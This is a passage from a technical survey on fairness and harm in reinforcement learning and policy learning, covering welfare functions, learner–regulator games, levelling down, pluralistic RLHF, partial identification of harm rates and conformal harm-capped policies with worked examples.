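In the second formula, $J_{(1)}$ is the lowest group return, $J_{(2)}$ the next lowest, and so on, and the weights $w_i$ decrease. Nearly equal weights make it close to the total, and putting almost all the weight on $J_{(1)}$ makes it close to max–min. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, three policies for two groups compare as follows:

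| Group returns | Mean | Nash | Gini | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 12 | **7** | 4.9 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 4 and 8 | 6 | **5.7** | **5.2** | 4 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5** |

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, require a welfare function to satisfy efficiency, impartiality and equity. Efficiency means the function rises when one group gains and no other loses, impartiality means it does not depend on which group is which, and equity means it rises when a better-off group gives something to a worse-off one without becoming the worse-off of the two. A simple total does not satisfy equity, because such a transfer leaves it unchanged.

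The choice of units can also change which policy max–min selects. If we measure the second group's returns in units half as large, their values double, which can change which group is worst off. Every product also doubles, so the Nash ranking stays the same. But Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero. If we add 10 to every return in the table, the products become 264, 252 and 225, and the most unequal policy ranks first.

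No fixed weights on the groups can always reproduce these criteria. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) imagine a taxi with three time steps left, which can give three rides in neighbourhood A, two in B, or one in each. For one ride in each to have the highest weighted sum, B's weight would have to be at least twice A's (to match three rides in A) and A's at least as large as B's (to match two rides in B), which is impossible with positive weights. Nash welfare selects one ride in each, because the product of the two neighbourhoods' rides is zero for the other options.

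### A game between a learner and a regulator

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises an expected sum, and the minimum over groups is not a sum. For any fixed weights on the groups, however, the weighted total of their returns is one. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, use this to turn the problem into a game between a *learner*, which picks policies, and a *regulator*, which picks weights. A simple version has five steps:

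1. Give all groups equal weight.
2. The learner multiplies each outcome by the weight of the group that receives it (or the sum of the weights, if several groups do) and trains a policy on the result with any standard algorithm.
3. The regulator estimates each group's return, averaged over all the policies so far, and names the group that is doing worst.
4. Each group's new weight is the share of rounds in which the regulator has named it. Return to step 2.
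5. After many rounds, output a mixture that draws one of the trained policies at random.

Suppose there are two groups and three available policies, with returns of $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.4, 0.4)$. If the learner and the regulator break ties in favour of the first group, the game starts like this:

| Round | Weights | Learner's policy | Average returns so far | Regulator names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
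| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | Group 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | Group 1 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.67, 0.33 | Group 2 |
| 4 | 0.33, 0.67 | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | Group 1 |

The mixture converges to a fair coin toss between the two extreme policies, which gives each group an expected return of 0.5. The learner never selects $(0.4, 0.4)$ because, with weights that sum to 1, that policy's weighted return is always 0.4, while one of the extreme policies has a weighted return of at least 0.5.

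The following argument shows why the mixture is close to the max–min solution. Let $v$ be the highest return that any mixture can guarantee to every group. Some mixture gives every group at least $v$, so whatever the weights, the learner's best policy has a weighted return of at least $v$. The average of these weighted returns over all rounds is therefore also at least $v$. If the regulator's weights lower that average almost as much as putting all the weight on the mixture's worst group in every round would have, the average is only slightly above what that group gets from the mixture. The worst group therefore gets almost $v$.

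The guarantee requires the regulator's choices to have this property, which game theorists call *no regret*. Eaton and colleagues get it by adding random noise to each group's record before the regulator picks the group with the worst one. Without noise, the procedure is *fictitious play*, which converges in the limit but can be exponentially slow.

The full problem maximises the total return subject to a floor for every group. The regulator puts a fixed weight on the group furthest below the floor, or no weight on any group if all of them meet it. This is the primal-dual method for expected costs, with one limit per group.

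### Groups that overlap

Protecting men, women, the young and the old separately can leave a combination of these groups unprotected. Suppose a city has equal numbers of young men, young women, older men and older women, and a policy gives young men and older women a return of 10 but young women and older men a return of 2. Men, women, young people and older people all average 6, so the four broad groups look equally well treated.

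A regulator therefore has to check the intersections. Eaton and colleagues count $2^d$ of them for $d$ attributes, or about a million for 20. In their bounds, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, which is only about 14 for a million groups. The regulator does not have to list the groups, but it needs a procedure that can find the worst-off one. For groups defined by combinations of attributes, the method with noise is efficient if such a procedure and a good reinforcement-learning algorithm are available, though either may be hard to build.

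The guarantees are loose. With 100 states, a total regulator weight of 1 and a tolerated error of 0.1, the bound for small problems is $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ rounds, each of which requires training a policy. The bound contains the sixth power of the number of states. The proof seems to need only the cube, but that would still give 3.2 billion rounds.

The experiment used fictitious play and was much faster. An agent moves around a network of nodes, which Eaton and colleagues divided into three groups by how many connections each node has. Each step earns 0.1 at a node in the least-connected group, 0.2 in the middle group and 0.3 in the best-connected group. With no minimum return for each group, the best policy is to go to a node in the best-connected group and stay there. When the minimum was set at 0.04 per step, all three groups met it after a few rounds. Ignoring travel, the agent must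 then spend at least 40% of its time in the least-connected group and 20% in the middle one, so the average return per step falls from 0.30 to at most 0.20.

Eaton and colleagues define a group's return as the total that its members receive. Suppose a tenth of a population gets 9 each and the rest get 1.1 each. Divided by the whole population, the two groups' totals are 0.9 and 0.99, so max–min would favour the small group, even though its members already get about eight times as much each. In the experiment, the middle group contained only one node, and the policy had to visit it far more often than any other. Dividing by group size avoids this problem, as does setting a separate floor for each group, which their method allows.

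### One coin toss or many

The coin toss between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ has a higher minimum expected return than $(0.4, 0.4)$, but whichever policy the decision-maker deploys leaves one group with nothing. The verdict depends on whether we take the expectation first or apply the welfare function first:

| | Lowest expected return | Expected lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 |

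Researchers disagree about whether to maximise the welfare of expected returns or the expected welfare. Siddique and colleagues argue that only the welfare of expected returns can guarantee fairness across groups. But their main theorem shows how to maximise expected welfare, which is lower than the welfare of expected returns when chance can change how the groups rank. Peng and colleagues also maximise expected welfare. They accept that the welfare of expected returns makes sense for repeated decisions but point out that it guarantees nothing about any single run.

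A coin toss protects the worst-off group better when it is repeated. If a city tosses the coin every week to decide which district gets a mobile clinic, each district gets about half of the visits over a year, which is better than the compromise. If it tosses once to decide where to build a hospital, one district goes without for decades. The single toss can be defended on the grounds that it gives both districts the same prospects, and better ones than the compromise would. This answers a complaint about prospects, but it does not help if protection is owed to whichever group ends up badly off.

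Eaton and colleagues warn that the individual policies in their mixture may badly violate the floors. They propose to count only shortfalls, so that a surplus under one policy cannot cancel a shortfall under another. But in their appendix they apply this to the group's average over the whole mixture, where the cancelling has already happened, and they note that the set of permitted mixtures stays the same. With a floor of 0.4, the coin toss still passes. To exclude it, the shortfall has to come before the average:

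$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max\{0,\ 0.4 - J_g(\pi)\}\big] \le 0 \quad \text{for every group } g.$$

The coin toss fails because its expected shortfall is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ for each group, while the compromise passes. A single policy that tosses the coin at the start of each run still passes this version, because its expected return is 0.5 for each group.

To protect groups within each run, the policy must remember what each group has received. Suppose the aim is to maximize the expected product of two groups' returns, and the last choice is between adding $(1, 1)$ and adding $(10, 0)$. If neither group has received anything, the first is better. If the groups have already received $(0, 10)$, the second is better, because it gives a product of $10 \times 10 = 100$ and the first gives only $1 \times 11 = 11$. Peng and colleagues therefore add the running totals to the state, rounded to a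 grid, much as a CVaR policy tracks its budget. With 100 possible totals per group, two groups need 10,000 combinations and five need ten billion, so the method suits only a few groups.

Learning algorithms can also fail to optimise the objective they are given. In a simulated farm with several crops, Siddique and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, PPO, on the total yield. The total reached 700, but the worst crop yielded 0.01. Training PPO on the generalised Gini instead raised the worst crop to 52 and lowered the total to 483. When they trained another algorithm, A2C, on the same Gini objective, the worst crop still yielded nothing. Steering the finished PPO policy towards fairness without retraining it raised the total to 804 but left the worst crop at 0.03. In a simpler simulation of two endangered species, steering gave the weaker species its highest numbers.

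### Equality and levelling down

Many methods require groups to do equally well, and a policy can meet that requirement by making the better-off group worse off. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines equal outcomes as the same expected outcome for people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender. Suppose a training course raises women's mean outcome from 3 to 5 and men's from 4 to 6, and there are enough places for everyone. Training everyone gives women a mean of 5 and men a mean of 6. The best policy with equal outcomes trains all the women and half the men, so both groups have a mean of 5. It denies half the men a useful course without helping any woman.

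Differences between groups remain a common measure of fairness. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) measures long-term fairness by how much the average expected gain in qualifications differs between groups. This difference is also zero if nobody gains anything, so only the rest of the objective can protect against levelling down.

Max–min removes the incentive to level down. If some policy gives every group the same return $v$, the max–min policy gives each group at least $v$. Eaton and colleagues say that every group does strictly better, but this is not always true, because the two policies can coincide, as in the coin toss. Max–min alone ranks returns of 5 and 6 equally with returns of 5 and 5, so it needs a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the highest total among the policies with the best minimum.

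Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, address a further problem, which is that the decision-maker and the groups often want different things. A lender wants profit, while borrowers care about their credit scores, and a default costs the two sides different amounts. Their objective is a weighted sum of the lender's profit, the two groups' scores and the equality between them. If $a$ is the lower group's expected score and $b$ the higher one's, the last two parts are

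$$w_Q(a + b) - w_F(b - a) = (w_Q + w_F)\,a + (w_Q - w_F)\,b.$$

This objective is a generalised Gini when $w_Q$ is larger than $w_F$. When the weights are equal, only the lower score counts, so the objective becomes max–min. When $w_F$ is larger, the better-off group's score has a negative weight, so lowering that score improves the objective, which is levelling down.

Blandin and Kash prove that, with equal weights, the disadvantaged group never does worse than under the lender's most profitable policy. No policy makes more profit than that one, so the policy that maximises profit plus a multiple of the lowest score must have a lowest score at least as high as that of the most profitable policy. The advantaged group can do worse but, except in ties, only if the disadvantaged group does better.

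They tested the idea in three small loan simulations with two groups, two rounds of lending and credit scores from 0 to 2. In one, repaying a loan lowered the disadvantaged group's score, as might happen if repayment exhausts a family's savings. A constraint that kept the scores of qualified applicants in the two groups within 0.05 of each other lowered both groups' average scores in all three simulations. In the first simulation, the constraint also failed to reduce the overall gap between the groups, because it ignored unqualified applicants. Giving profit, scores and equality the same weight raised both groups' scores in every simulation and cost the lender less than pure max–min did. The proofs cover only two groups that do not overlap, and the system must track the accumulated gap between them.

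### When the people who train a model disagree

The same problem arises in language models when the groups are people with different values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted scores. A page from Carnegie Mellon University describes how fitting a single reward model reduces people's disagreements to one majority compromise and can marginalise minorities. Suppose 90% of raters value one answer at 1 and the other 10% value it at 0, while everyone values a second answer at 0.8. The first answer has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.8, but max–min selects the second.

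In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the model on whichever reward function is currently worst served. *MPO* (2025) credits MaxMin-RLHF with fairer results but notes that it requires several training runs and that poor estimates of the reward functions can lead to unintended behaviour.

Max–min also needs scores that are comparable between people. People's choices between answers don't provide such scores, because adding 5 to all of one person's scores changes none of their choices but can change who counts as worst off. If one person dislikes every possible answer, max–min can give them a small gain at the expense of a large loss to someone else. For example, if that person rates two answers at 0.1 and 0.2, and another person rates them at 0.9 and 0.3, max–min selects the second answer, which raises the first person's score by 0.1 and lowers the other's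 by 0.6.

*Policy Aggregation* (2024) uses voting theory to avoid comparing different people's scores. Under *quantile fairness*, a policy is acceptable if every person ranks it above at least a given share $q$ of the alternatives. Each person's ranking of policies stays the same if we rescale their scores or add a constant. The earlier algorithm for quantile fairness solved linear programmes that grow with the number of states and actions, so it can't be used on anything like a language model.

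*Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, replaces these programmes with repeated calls to any standard training algorithm. As in the game between learner and regulator, each round trains a policy on a weighted sum of people's rewards, then raises the weights of those below their target. The paper reports fairness close to that of the earlier method with far less computation and data. It does not run the method on a language model.

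The new algorithm compares a policy with mixtures of people's favorite policies. Some mixture always ranks above at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of the others for every person. If no return is negative, an equal mixture also gives each of $n$ people at least $1/n$ of their best possible return, but with ten people that is only 10%. In the two-group example, the equal mixture of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ beats half of the alternatives for each group. This mixture is again the coin toss, which may be tolerable for someone who has hundreds of conversations with a model but less so for someone who asks one important question.

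A model need not give everyone the same answer. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (October 2026) distinguishes models that present a range of reasonable views, models that users can steer towards their own perspective, and models whose answers match the distribution of views in a population. If answers are private, steering can give each group what it prefers without any aggregation. Steering cannot settle questions where one person's answer affects others, such as whether a model should help with a given kind of persuasion. The survey also recommends stating whose judgements define success, and lists sampling, uncertainty and aggregation among the unsolved problems.

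Siddique et al. (2026), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, learn several reward functions from comparisons of overall welfare. The people who make the comparisons therefore decide how to balance the objectives. The experiments used simulated teachers with various biases and errors instead of people.

### Harmed people in well-treated groups

Critics of group protection object that a group's mean can still hide harm to individuals. Suppose Wu and colleagues' drug benefits 80% of people in the worst-off group and harms 20%. A max–min policy would give that group the drug, but a cap on individual harm might forbid it.

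Defenders can reply that a group's outcomes are measurable. A randomised trial can show how a group fares under each treatment, although it usually cannot show which members the treatment harmed. Bian and colleagues studied records of a government training programme and found that one demographic group had a nearly 20% lower probability of securing an internship than another. They also give examples of how equal admission can produce unequal results, such as when some people lack transport or have to care for relatives. A programme can respond to a finding like this by paying for transport or childcare. Doctors who know only that a treatment harms a fifth of patients cannot target help in this way, because they do not know which patients are harmed.

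Dividing people into finer groups brings each group's average closer to its members' individual outcomes, but soon leaves too little data per group. In a trial of 10,000 people, almost all of the million or so intersections of 20 binary attributes are empty. Estimation error also distorts the choice of the worst-off group. If 100 groups have the same true mean and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate will typically be about 0.25 too low, and a max–min policy will divert resources to a group that appears worst off only because of sampling error.

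Group protection also covers only groups defined by characteristics that someone chose to record. CVaR does not have this limit, but it does not identify the people it protects, so a decision-maker who wants to know who does badly under a policy still has to decide which characteristics to collect.

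## Can the harm rate be known and controlled from data?

Because a trial cannot measure how many people a treatment harms, Dawid and Senn leave individual harm out of the decision. Other statisticians have worked out how far data can narrow the range of possible harm rates, and how to keep a policy's harm rate below a set limit when only that range is known.

### What a perfect experiment leaves open

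Suppose the outcome is recovery, and let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of a group who recover under the reference and under the action. People again fall into four types. Once we fix the harm rate $h$, the two recovery rates determine the shares of the other three types:

| Type | Share | With $p_0 = 0.3$, $p_1 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers only under the reference (harmed) | $h$ | $h$ |
| Recovers only under the action (helped) | $p_1 - p_0 + h$ | $0.2 + h$ |
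| Recovers either way | $p_0 - h$ | $0.3 - h$ |
| Recovers in neither case | $1 - p_1 - h$ | $0.5 - h$ |

No share can be negative, so

$$\max(0,\ p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min(p_0,\ 1 - p_1).$$

In the example, the harm rate can be anything from 0 to 30%. A trial with a million patients would measure the 30% and the 50% more precisely, but every value of $h$ in that range would still fit the data. The harm rate is *partially identified*, meaning that even unlimited data can only narrow it to a range. If a person's two potential outcomes are independent, the harm rate is $p_0(1 - p_1) = 0.3 \times 0.5 = 15\%$, but no trial can check whether they are.

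The width of the range is the smallest of $p_0$, $1 - p_0$, $p_1$ and $1 - p_1$. Kallus proves that data determine the harm rate only where one of the two outcomes is certain. If a disease kills 99% of untreated patients, treatment can harm at most the other 1%. The range is widest when both rates are one half. In Kallus's example, a website has a 50% click rate with both its old version and its new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of the users start clicking and the other half stop.

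Giving each patient both treatments in turn would reveal both outcomes only if the first treatment had no lasting effect and the patient's condition stayed the same. These assumptions might be reasonable for a recurring headache, but not for survival or finding a job.

### Narrowing the range with recorded characteristics

If the records divide people into groups, the same limits apply within each group, and averaging them gives limits for the whole population:

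$$\sum_x \Pr(x)\max\{0,\ p_0(x) - p_1(x)\} \;\le\; h \;\le\; \sum_x \Pr(x)\min\{p_0(x),\ 1 - p_1(x)\}.$$

Kallus proves that these bounds are sharp, so nobody can tighten them without a further assumption. How much they help depends on what the records predict. Here are three populations in which 30% recover untreated and 50% recover treated, each split into equal halves by a recorded characteristic:

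| Recovery in one half (untreated → treated) | Recovery in the other half | Possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% → 50% | 30% → 50% | 0 to 30% |
| 50% → 90% | 10% → 10% | 0 to 10% |
| 10% → 90% | 50% → 10% | 20% to 30% |

In the last population, the data prove that treating everyone harms at least a fifth of people, because half of the population does 40 points worse on average. The lower bound on the harm rate is above zero only if some treated group does worse on average, so it is always zero for a policy that treats only groups with a positive average effect. No trial can prove that such a policy harms anyone. Nor can a trial rule out harm, unless the outcome with treatment or the outcome without it is certain in every treated group. The policy with the best average treats only groups that benefit on average, so a harm cap that restricts it does so because of harm that may not exist.

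For any set of groups, the average loss in those groups multiplied by their share of the population is a valid lower bound on the harm rate, so choosing the wrong groups loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. Similarly, both $p_0(x)$ and $1 - p_1(x)$ are upper limits on the harm rate in every group, so picking the larger by mistake only loosens the upper bound. Kallus's method chooses the groups with one part of the data and evaluates them with another, because groups chosen and evaluated on the same data could show a loss by chance.

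In Kallus's simulation, the range of possible harm rates shrank from 0–50% to a single value of 25% as the recorded characteristics went from useless to fully predictive. Kallus also returned to the French counselling experiment and compared standard benefits, public counselling and private counselling, again with re-employment within six months as the outcome. There the characteristics were not very informative and tightened the bounds only somewhat. They did raise the lower bound from zero to a positive value, even after allowing for sampling error, for moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling and from private to public counselling. So each of these changes would leave some jobseekers out of work who would otherwise have found it, although they cannot be identified from the data. Kallus suggests looking first at groups whose average effect is zero or below.

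### Choosing a value within the range

A decision-maker with a harm cap has to choose which value in the range to hold against it. Wu and colleagues propose three strategies.

The *pessimistic* strategy uses the upper bound on the harm rate, $\min\{p_0(x), 1 - p_1(x)\}$, in every group. This guarantees that the harm rate stays within the cap, but the harm rate reaches the bound only if nobody in the group would recover under both options, or if everyone would recover under at least one. Wu and colleagues consider these cases rare.

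The *conservative* strategy lowers the highest of these bounds to the value that the group bounds exceed for only 5% or 10% of people. This does not ensure that the true harm rate stays under the cap with 95% or 90% probability, although Wu and colleagues say it does. Suppose the upper bound is 5% for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the remaining tenth. The 10% version counts everyone's harm as 5%, so a policy that treats everybody appears to meet a 5% cap. But the strategy understates harm for the tenth who may face the most, and the worst-case harm rate is actually $0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 9\%$.

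The *expert-knowledge* strategy assumes a minimum correlation $\rho$ between a person's two potential outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, the correlation determines the harm rate:

$$h = p_0(1 - p_1) - \rho\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)\,p_1(1 - p_1)}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.3$ and $p_1 = 0.5$, the correlation can only lie between about −0.65 and 0.65. The last column of this table shows how many members of such a group a hospital could treat under a 5% cap:

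| Correlation | Harm rate | Share it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | 30% | 17% |
| 0 | 15% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 8.1% | 62% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 100% |

Experts who cannot put a number on the correlation may still be willing to say that it is not negative. That assumption alone lowers the upper bound to $p_0(1 - p_1)$, half the pessimistic value here. Li and colleagues make the same assumption for their less cautious bound, arguing that healthy patients tend to do well either way.

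The argument is weaker within a group of people who share a record, because the record already captures part of what makes some people healthier than others. The remaining differences may make people who would recover with treatment less likely to recover without it. For example, if a disease has two subtypes that doctors cannot tell apart, and a drug cures one and aggravates the other, the patients who would recover with the drug are largely those who would not recover without it. In Mueller and Pearl's example, which has this structure, the drug harms 21% of men, compared with about 11% if recovery with the drug were independent of recovery without it.

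Wu and colleagues tested the strategies on simulated samples of 1,000 people with a 5% cap on the harm rate. The policy with the highest average return harmed about 15% of people and had a success rate of 0.56. The capped policies reduced harm to around 5% and the success rate to about 0.52. When the experts claimed a correlation of at least 0.1 but the true value was zero, harm slightly exceeded the cap. The study did not test negative correlations.

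They also applied the strategies to records of 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart within a day of admission. The outcome was survival beyond 30 days. The policy with the best average would have given the catheter to 75% of patients. Under a 5% cap, the pessimistic and conservative policies gave it to 38–40%, about the same share as the doctors had. The estimated harm rate of the doctors' own decisions ranged from 5.5% to 7.9%, depending only on the assumed correlation. The learned policies appeared to save more patients than the doctors with less harm, but the comparison used the same fitted models that produced the policies and did not account for anything the doctors knew beyond the 50 recorded characteristics.

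For outcomes with more than two levels, the ranges rarely have simple formulas, so Ben-Michael (2025), in *Partial identification via conditional linear programs*, computes their endpoints by linear programming. The unknowns are the shares of people with each pair of potential outcomes, and the constraints are that these shares match the distributions known from the data. In an application to Oregon's 2008 Medicaid lottery, the outcome is a count of emergency visits from 0 to 10, which gives 121 pairs and 21 independent constraints. Deriving a formula could mean checking up to about $10^{23}$ candidate solutions for each kind of person, while a standard solver needs to visit only a few. Ben-Michael also shows how to learn the policy with the best worst-case value.

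### Treating harm as a hypothesis to reject

The pessimistic strategy has a practical weakness, because it needs accurate estimates of $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$. If those are wrong, the policy can break the cap. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Ying Jin and Naoki Egami remove that dependence for randomised trials. For a yes-or-no outcome and a cap $\alpha$, their learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

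$$\Pr\{Y_{\text{new}}(\hat\pi(X_{\text{new}})) < Y_{\text{new}}(0)\} \le \alpha$$

for a new person from the same population, however poor the estimates are.

The idea is to start from the hypothesis that the action would harm this person, and to act only if the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Statisticians measure such evidence with a *p-value*, where a smaller value means stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Here the p-value $p$ has to satisfy

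$$\Pr\{\text{the action would harm the person and } p \le \alpha\} \le \alpha.$$

A policy that acts only when $p \le \alpha$ satisfies the cap. But calculating such a p-value seems to require past cases of harm, and nobody has ever observed one.

Jin and Egami replace harm with an observable warning sign, which they call a *proxy label*. A person harmed by a treatment would fail with it and recover without it. The method therefore flags all trial participants who failed with the treatment or recovered without it. This group includes everyone the treatment would harm, along with many people it would not.

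### Using the more informative arm

The number of false alarms depends on the arm. Suppose a trial has equal numbers of younger and older patients:

| | Recover untreated | Recover treated | Flagged if treated | Flagged if untreated | Highest possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Older | 10% | 30% | 70% | 10% | 10% |

The treated arm gives the tighter limit on harm for younger patients, while the untreated arm does for older patients, because treatment can harm only the 10% of them who would recover without it. An analyst who used only the treated arm would reach a 10% cap on harm after treating all the younger patients and a seventh of the older ones. Using the tighter limit for each age group, the analyst could treat everyone without exceeding the cap.

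Jin and Egami call this choice *selective calibration*. For a trial that assigned treatment by a fair coin, the whole method has five steps:

1. Split the trial data into a training part and a calibration part. From the training part, estimate the recovery rates $\hat p_0(x)$ and $\hat p_1(x)$, the worst-case harm rate $\hat\gamma(x) = \min\{\hat p_0(x), 1 - \hat p_1(x)\}$, and the ratio $r(x) = (\hat p_1(x) - \hat p_0(x))/\hat\gamma(x)$.
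2. In the calibration part, look at each participant's characteristics. If $1 - \hat p_1(x) \le \hat p_0(x)$, keep the participant only if they were in the treated arm. Otherwise, keep them only if they were in the untreated arm.
3. Flag the kept participants who failed with treatment or recovered without it.
4. For a new person, count the flagged participants whose ratio is at least as high as the new person's. With $n$ participants kept, the p-value is
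$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of such flagged participants}}{1 + n}.$$
5. Choose the action if $p \le \alpha$ and $\hat p_1(x) > \hat p_0(x)$. Otherwise choose the reference.

With 399 kept participants and a cap of 5%, the policy treats a new person if at most 19 flagged participants rank at least as high as that person, since $(1 + 19)/400 = 5\%$. With $n$ kept participants, the p-value cannot fall below $1/(1+n)$, so the policy needs at least 19 kept participants to treat anyone under a 5% cap and at least 99 under a 1% cap.

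### Why the guarantee holds in a trial

We first assume that we can see which people the treatment would harm. We then put the 399 kept participants and the new person in one list of 400. Everyone in the trial had a one-half chance of being kept, because a coin flip assigned the arms and step 2 keeps exactly one arm for each kind of person. The new person is therefore equally likely to be in any position among the 400.

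If we rank the harmed people on the list by their ratio, highest first, at most 20 of them can be in the top 20, so the chance that the new person is harmed and in the top 20 is at most $20/400 = 5\%$. In reality we can count only flagged participants. But every harmed participant is flagged, so this count is at least as high as a count of harmed participants would be, and the policy treats a harmed person no more often than it would if we could count the harmed directly.

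The policy meets the cap even if $\hat p_0$ and $\hat p_1$ are inaccurate. Poor estimates put people in the wrong order or keep the less informative arm, so the policy treats fewer people or the wrong people. When the trial assigned treatment with known but unequal probabilities, the guarantee still holds exactly if each kept participant is weighted in inverse proportion to their probability of being kept.

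The ratio $r(x)$ is the priority score of Scauda and colleagues when everyone starts with no treatment. Jin and Egami prove that, if the estimates are good, the policy's mean outcome approaches the highest that any policy can reach while meeting the cap for every harm rate the data allow. If people's two potential outcomes are positively correlated, the policy withholds treatment from some people who could be treated if the true harm rate were known.

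### When nobody controlled who was treated

In ordinary records, the chance that each person received the treatment is unknown, so the analyst must estimate the weights. Jin and Egami adjust the estimated weights until the kept participants match the full sample on two quantities, one of which is the estimated worst-case harm among the people the policy would treat. In large samples, the harm rate then stays within the cap if either the model of who got the treatment or the model of the outcomes is correct. If the errors of both models shrink like $n^{-1/4}$, any excess over the cap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

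This guarantee is weaker than in a trial because it holds only in the limit of large samples and requires the recorded characteristics to capture everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. In simulations designed to make both models wrong, the policies moderately exceeded the cap.

### What the cap promises

The probability in the guarantee is an average over possible trials as well as over people. A hospital runs one trial and gets one policy, whose harm rate may exceed the cap. With 399 kept participants and a 5% cap, the share of people who would be both treated and flagged has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points across trials and exceeds 5% in almost half of them. In the worst case, everyone both treated and flagged is harmed. Applying the policy to more people does not average out this variation, because they all get the same policy.

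A Seldonian test, by contrast, caps the probability that the learned policy breaks its limit. The conformal method can do something similar if the analyst sets a stricter target. In this example, allowing 13 flagged people out of 400 (3.25%) would keep the share under 5% in at least 95% of trials.

The average over people has the same weakness as other population-wide caps. In the example with two age groups, a 5% cap leads the policy to treat only the younger patients, each of whom may then face a 10% chance of harm. Jin and Egami show that calibrating only on members of one group makes the cap hold within that group. This protects groups that the analyst names in advance, if each group has enough participants. It does not limit the risk for people with a particular combination of characteristics or for any one person.

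### Simulated trials at the worst case

Jin and Egami simulated trials of 500 to 2,000 people with up to 20 recorded characteristics. They made the harm rate as high as the recovery rates allow, set a cap of 10%, and repeated each setting 200 times. They compared their conformal policies with three others: a policy that maximises the average, Li and colleagues' capped policy, and a simple rule that estimates each person's worst-case harm and treats the lowest-risk people until the estimates add up to the cap. All three went far over 10%, while the conformal policies stayed close to it, even in trials of 500 people, where only about 60 participants remained for calibration after training and selection.

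The failure of the simple rule is the most informative result, because the rule uses the same worst-case bound as the conformal method and lacks only the calibration. Like an algorithm that picks the action with the lowest estimated loss, it tends to select people whose risk it has underestimated. The comparison with Li and colleagues is less fair, because their method assumes that the correlation is not negative and the simulation violates this by design. The simulation shows how much worse their method does when the assumption is false, but not how often it is false.

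Another simulation compared maximising the mean outcome with maximising the number of people treated. Half of the population gained 30 points on average but had a worst-case harm rate of 35%. The other half barely responded to the treatment, and their risk was small. Under a 1% cap on the harm rate, the version that maximised the mean used most of its allowance on the first half, where it could treat at most about one person in eighteen. The version that maximised the number treated concentrated on the other half, including a group whose average effect was slightly negative. Maximising the number treated can therefore lead to treating people who lose on average, even under a strict cap.

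### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The method's first real application uses an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated how strongly they believed it. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to either a conversation with a GPT model instructed to talk them out of the belief or a neutral conversation with the model, then asked for a new rating. The persuasive conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

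Jin and Egami asked who should have the persuasive conversation if it may harm at most 2.5% of people. They counted a final rating below 50 as a success. A person is harmed if they would end below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. They used 40% of participants to train the models, with characteristics such as age, politics, trust in AI, the initial rating and the text of the theory. Another 40% served for calibration, and the remaining 667 people for testing:

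| Policy | People treated | Estimated worst-case harm rate | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Conformal, highest mean | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal, most people treated | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |

Based on the success rates alone, up to 10% of people could be harmed if everyone had the persuasive conversation, since 10% succeeded without it. Using people's recorded characteristics lowered the estimated upper limit to 3.9%. The conformal policy that maximises the mean left out 62 people. This lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points, or about 13 people, and the worst-case harm rate by 1.4 points, or about 10 people.

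These differences are small compared with the standard errors, which are about 1 point for the harm rates and more than 2 points for the success rates. Jin and Egami write that treating everyone violates the cap, but 3.9% is an estimate of the highest harm rate consistent with the data, so the true rate could be below 2.5%, or even zero.

The policy mostly treated people with a firm initial belief. Few of them would have ended below 50 after a neutral conversation, so few could count as harmed under this definition, and they had the most to gain. Familiarity with AI and trust in it made little difference to who was treated. Because the outcome is yes-or-no, the definition ignores how much a belief changes. Someone who would rate their belief at 49 after the neutral conversation and 51 after the persuasive one counts as harmed, but someone who would go from 60 to 100 does not.

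## Should what would have happened count?

Better bounds on the harm rate help a decision-maker only if the harm rate should affect what a policy does. Even if statisticians knew how many people a treatment would harm, some would limit that number, while others would ignore it and consider only the outcomes each treatment produces.

### The same odds for men and women

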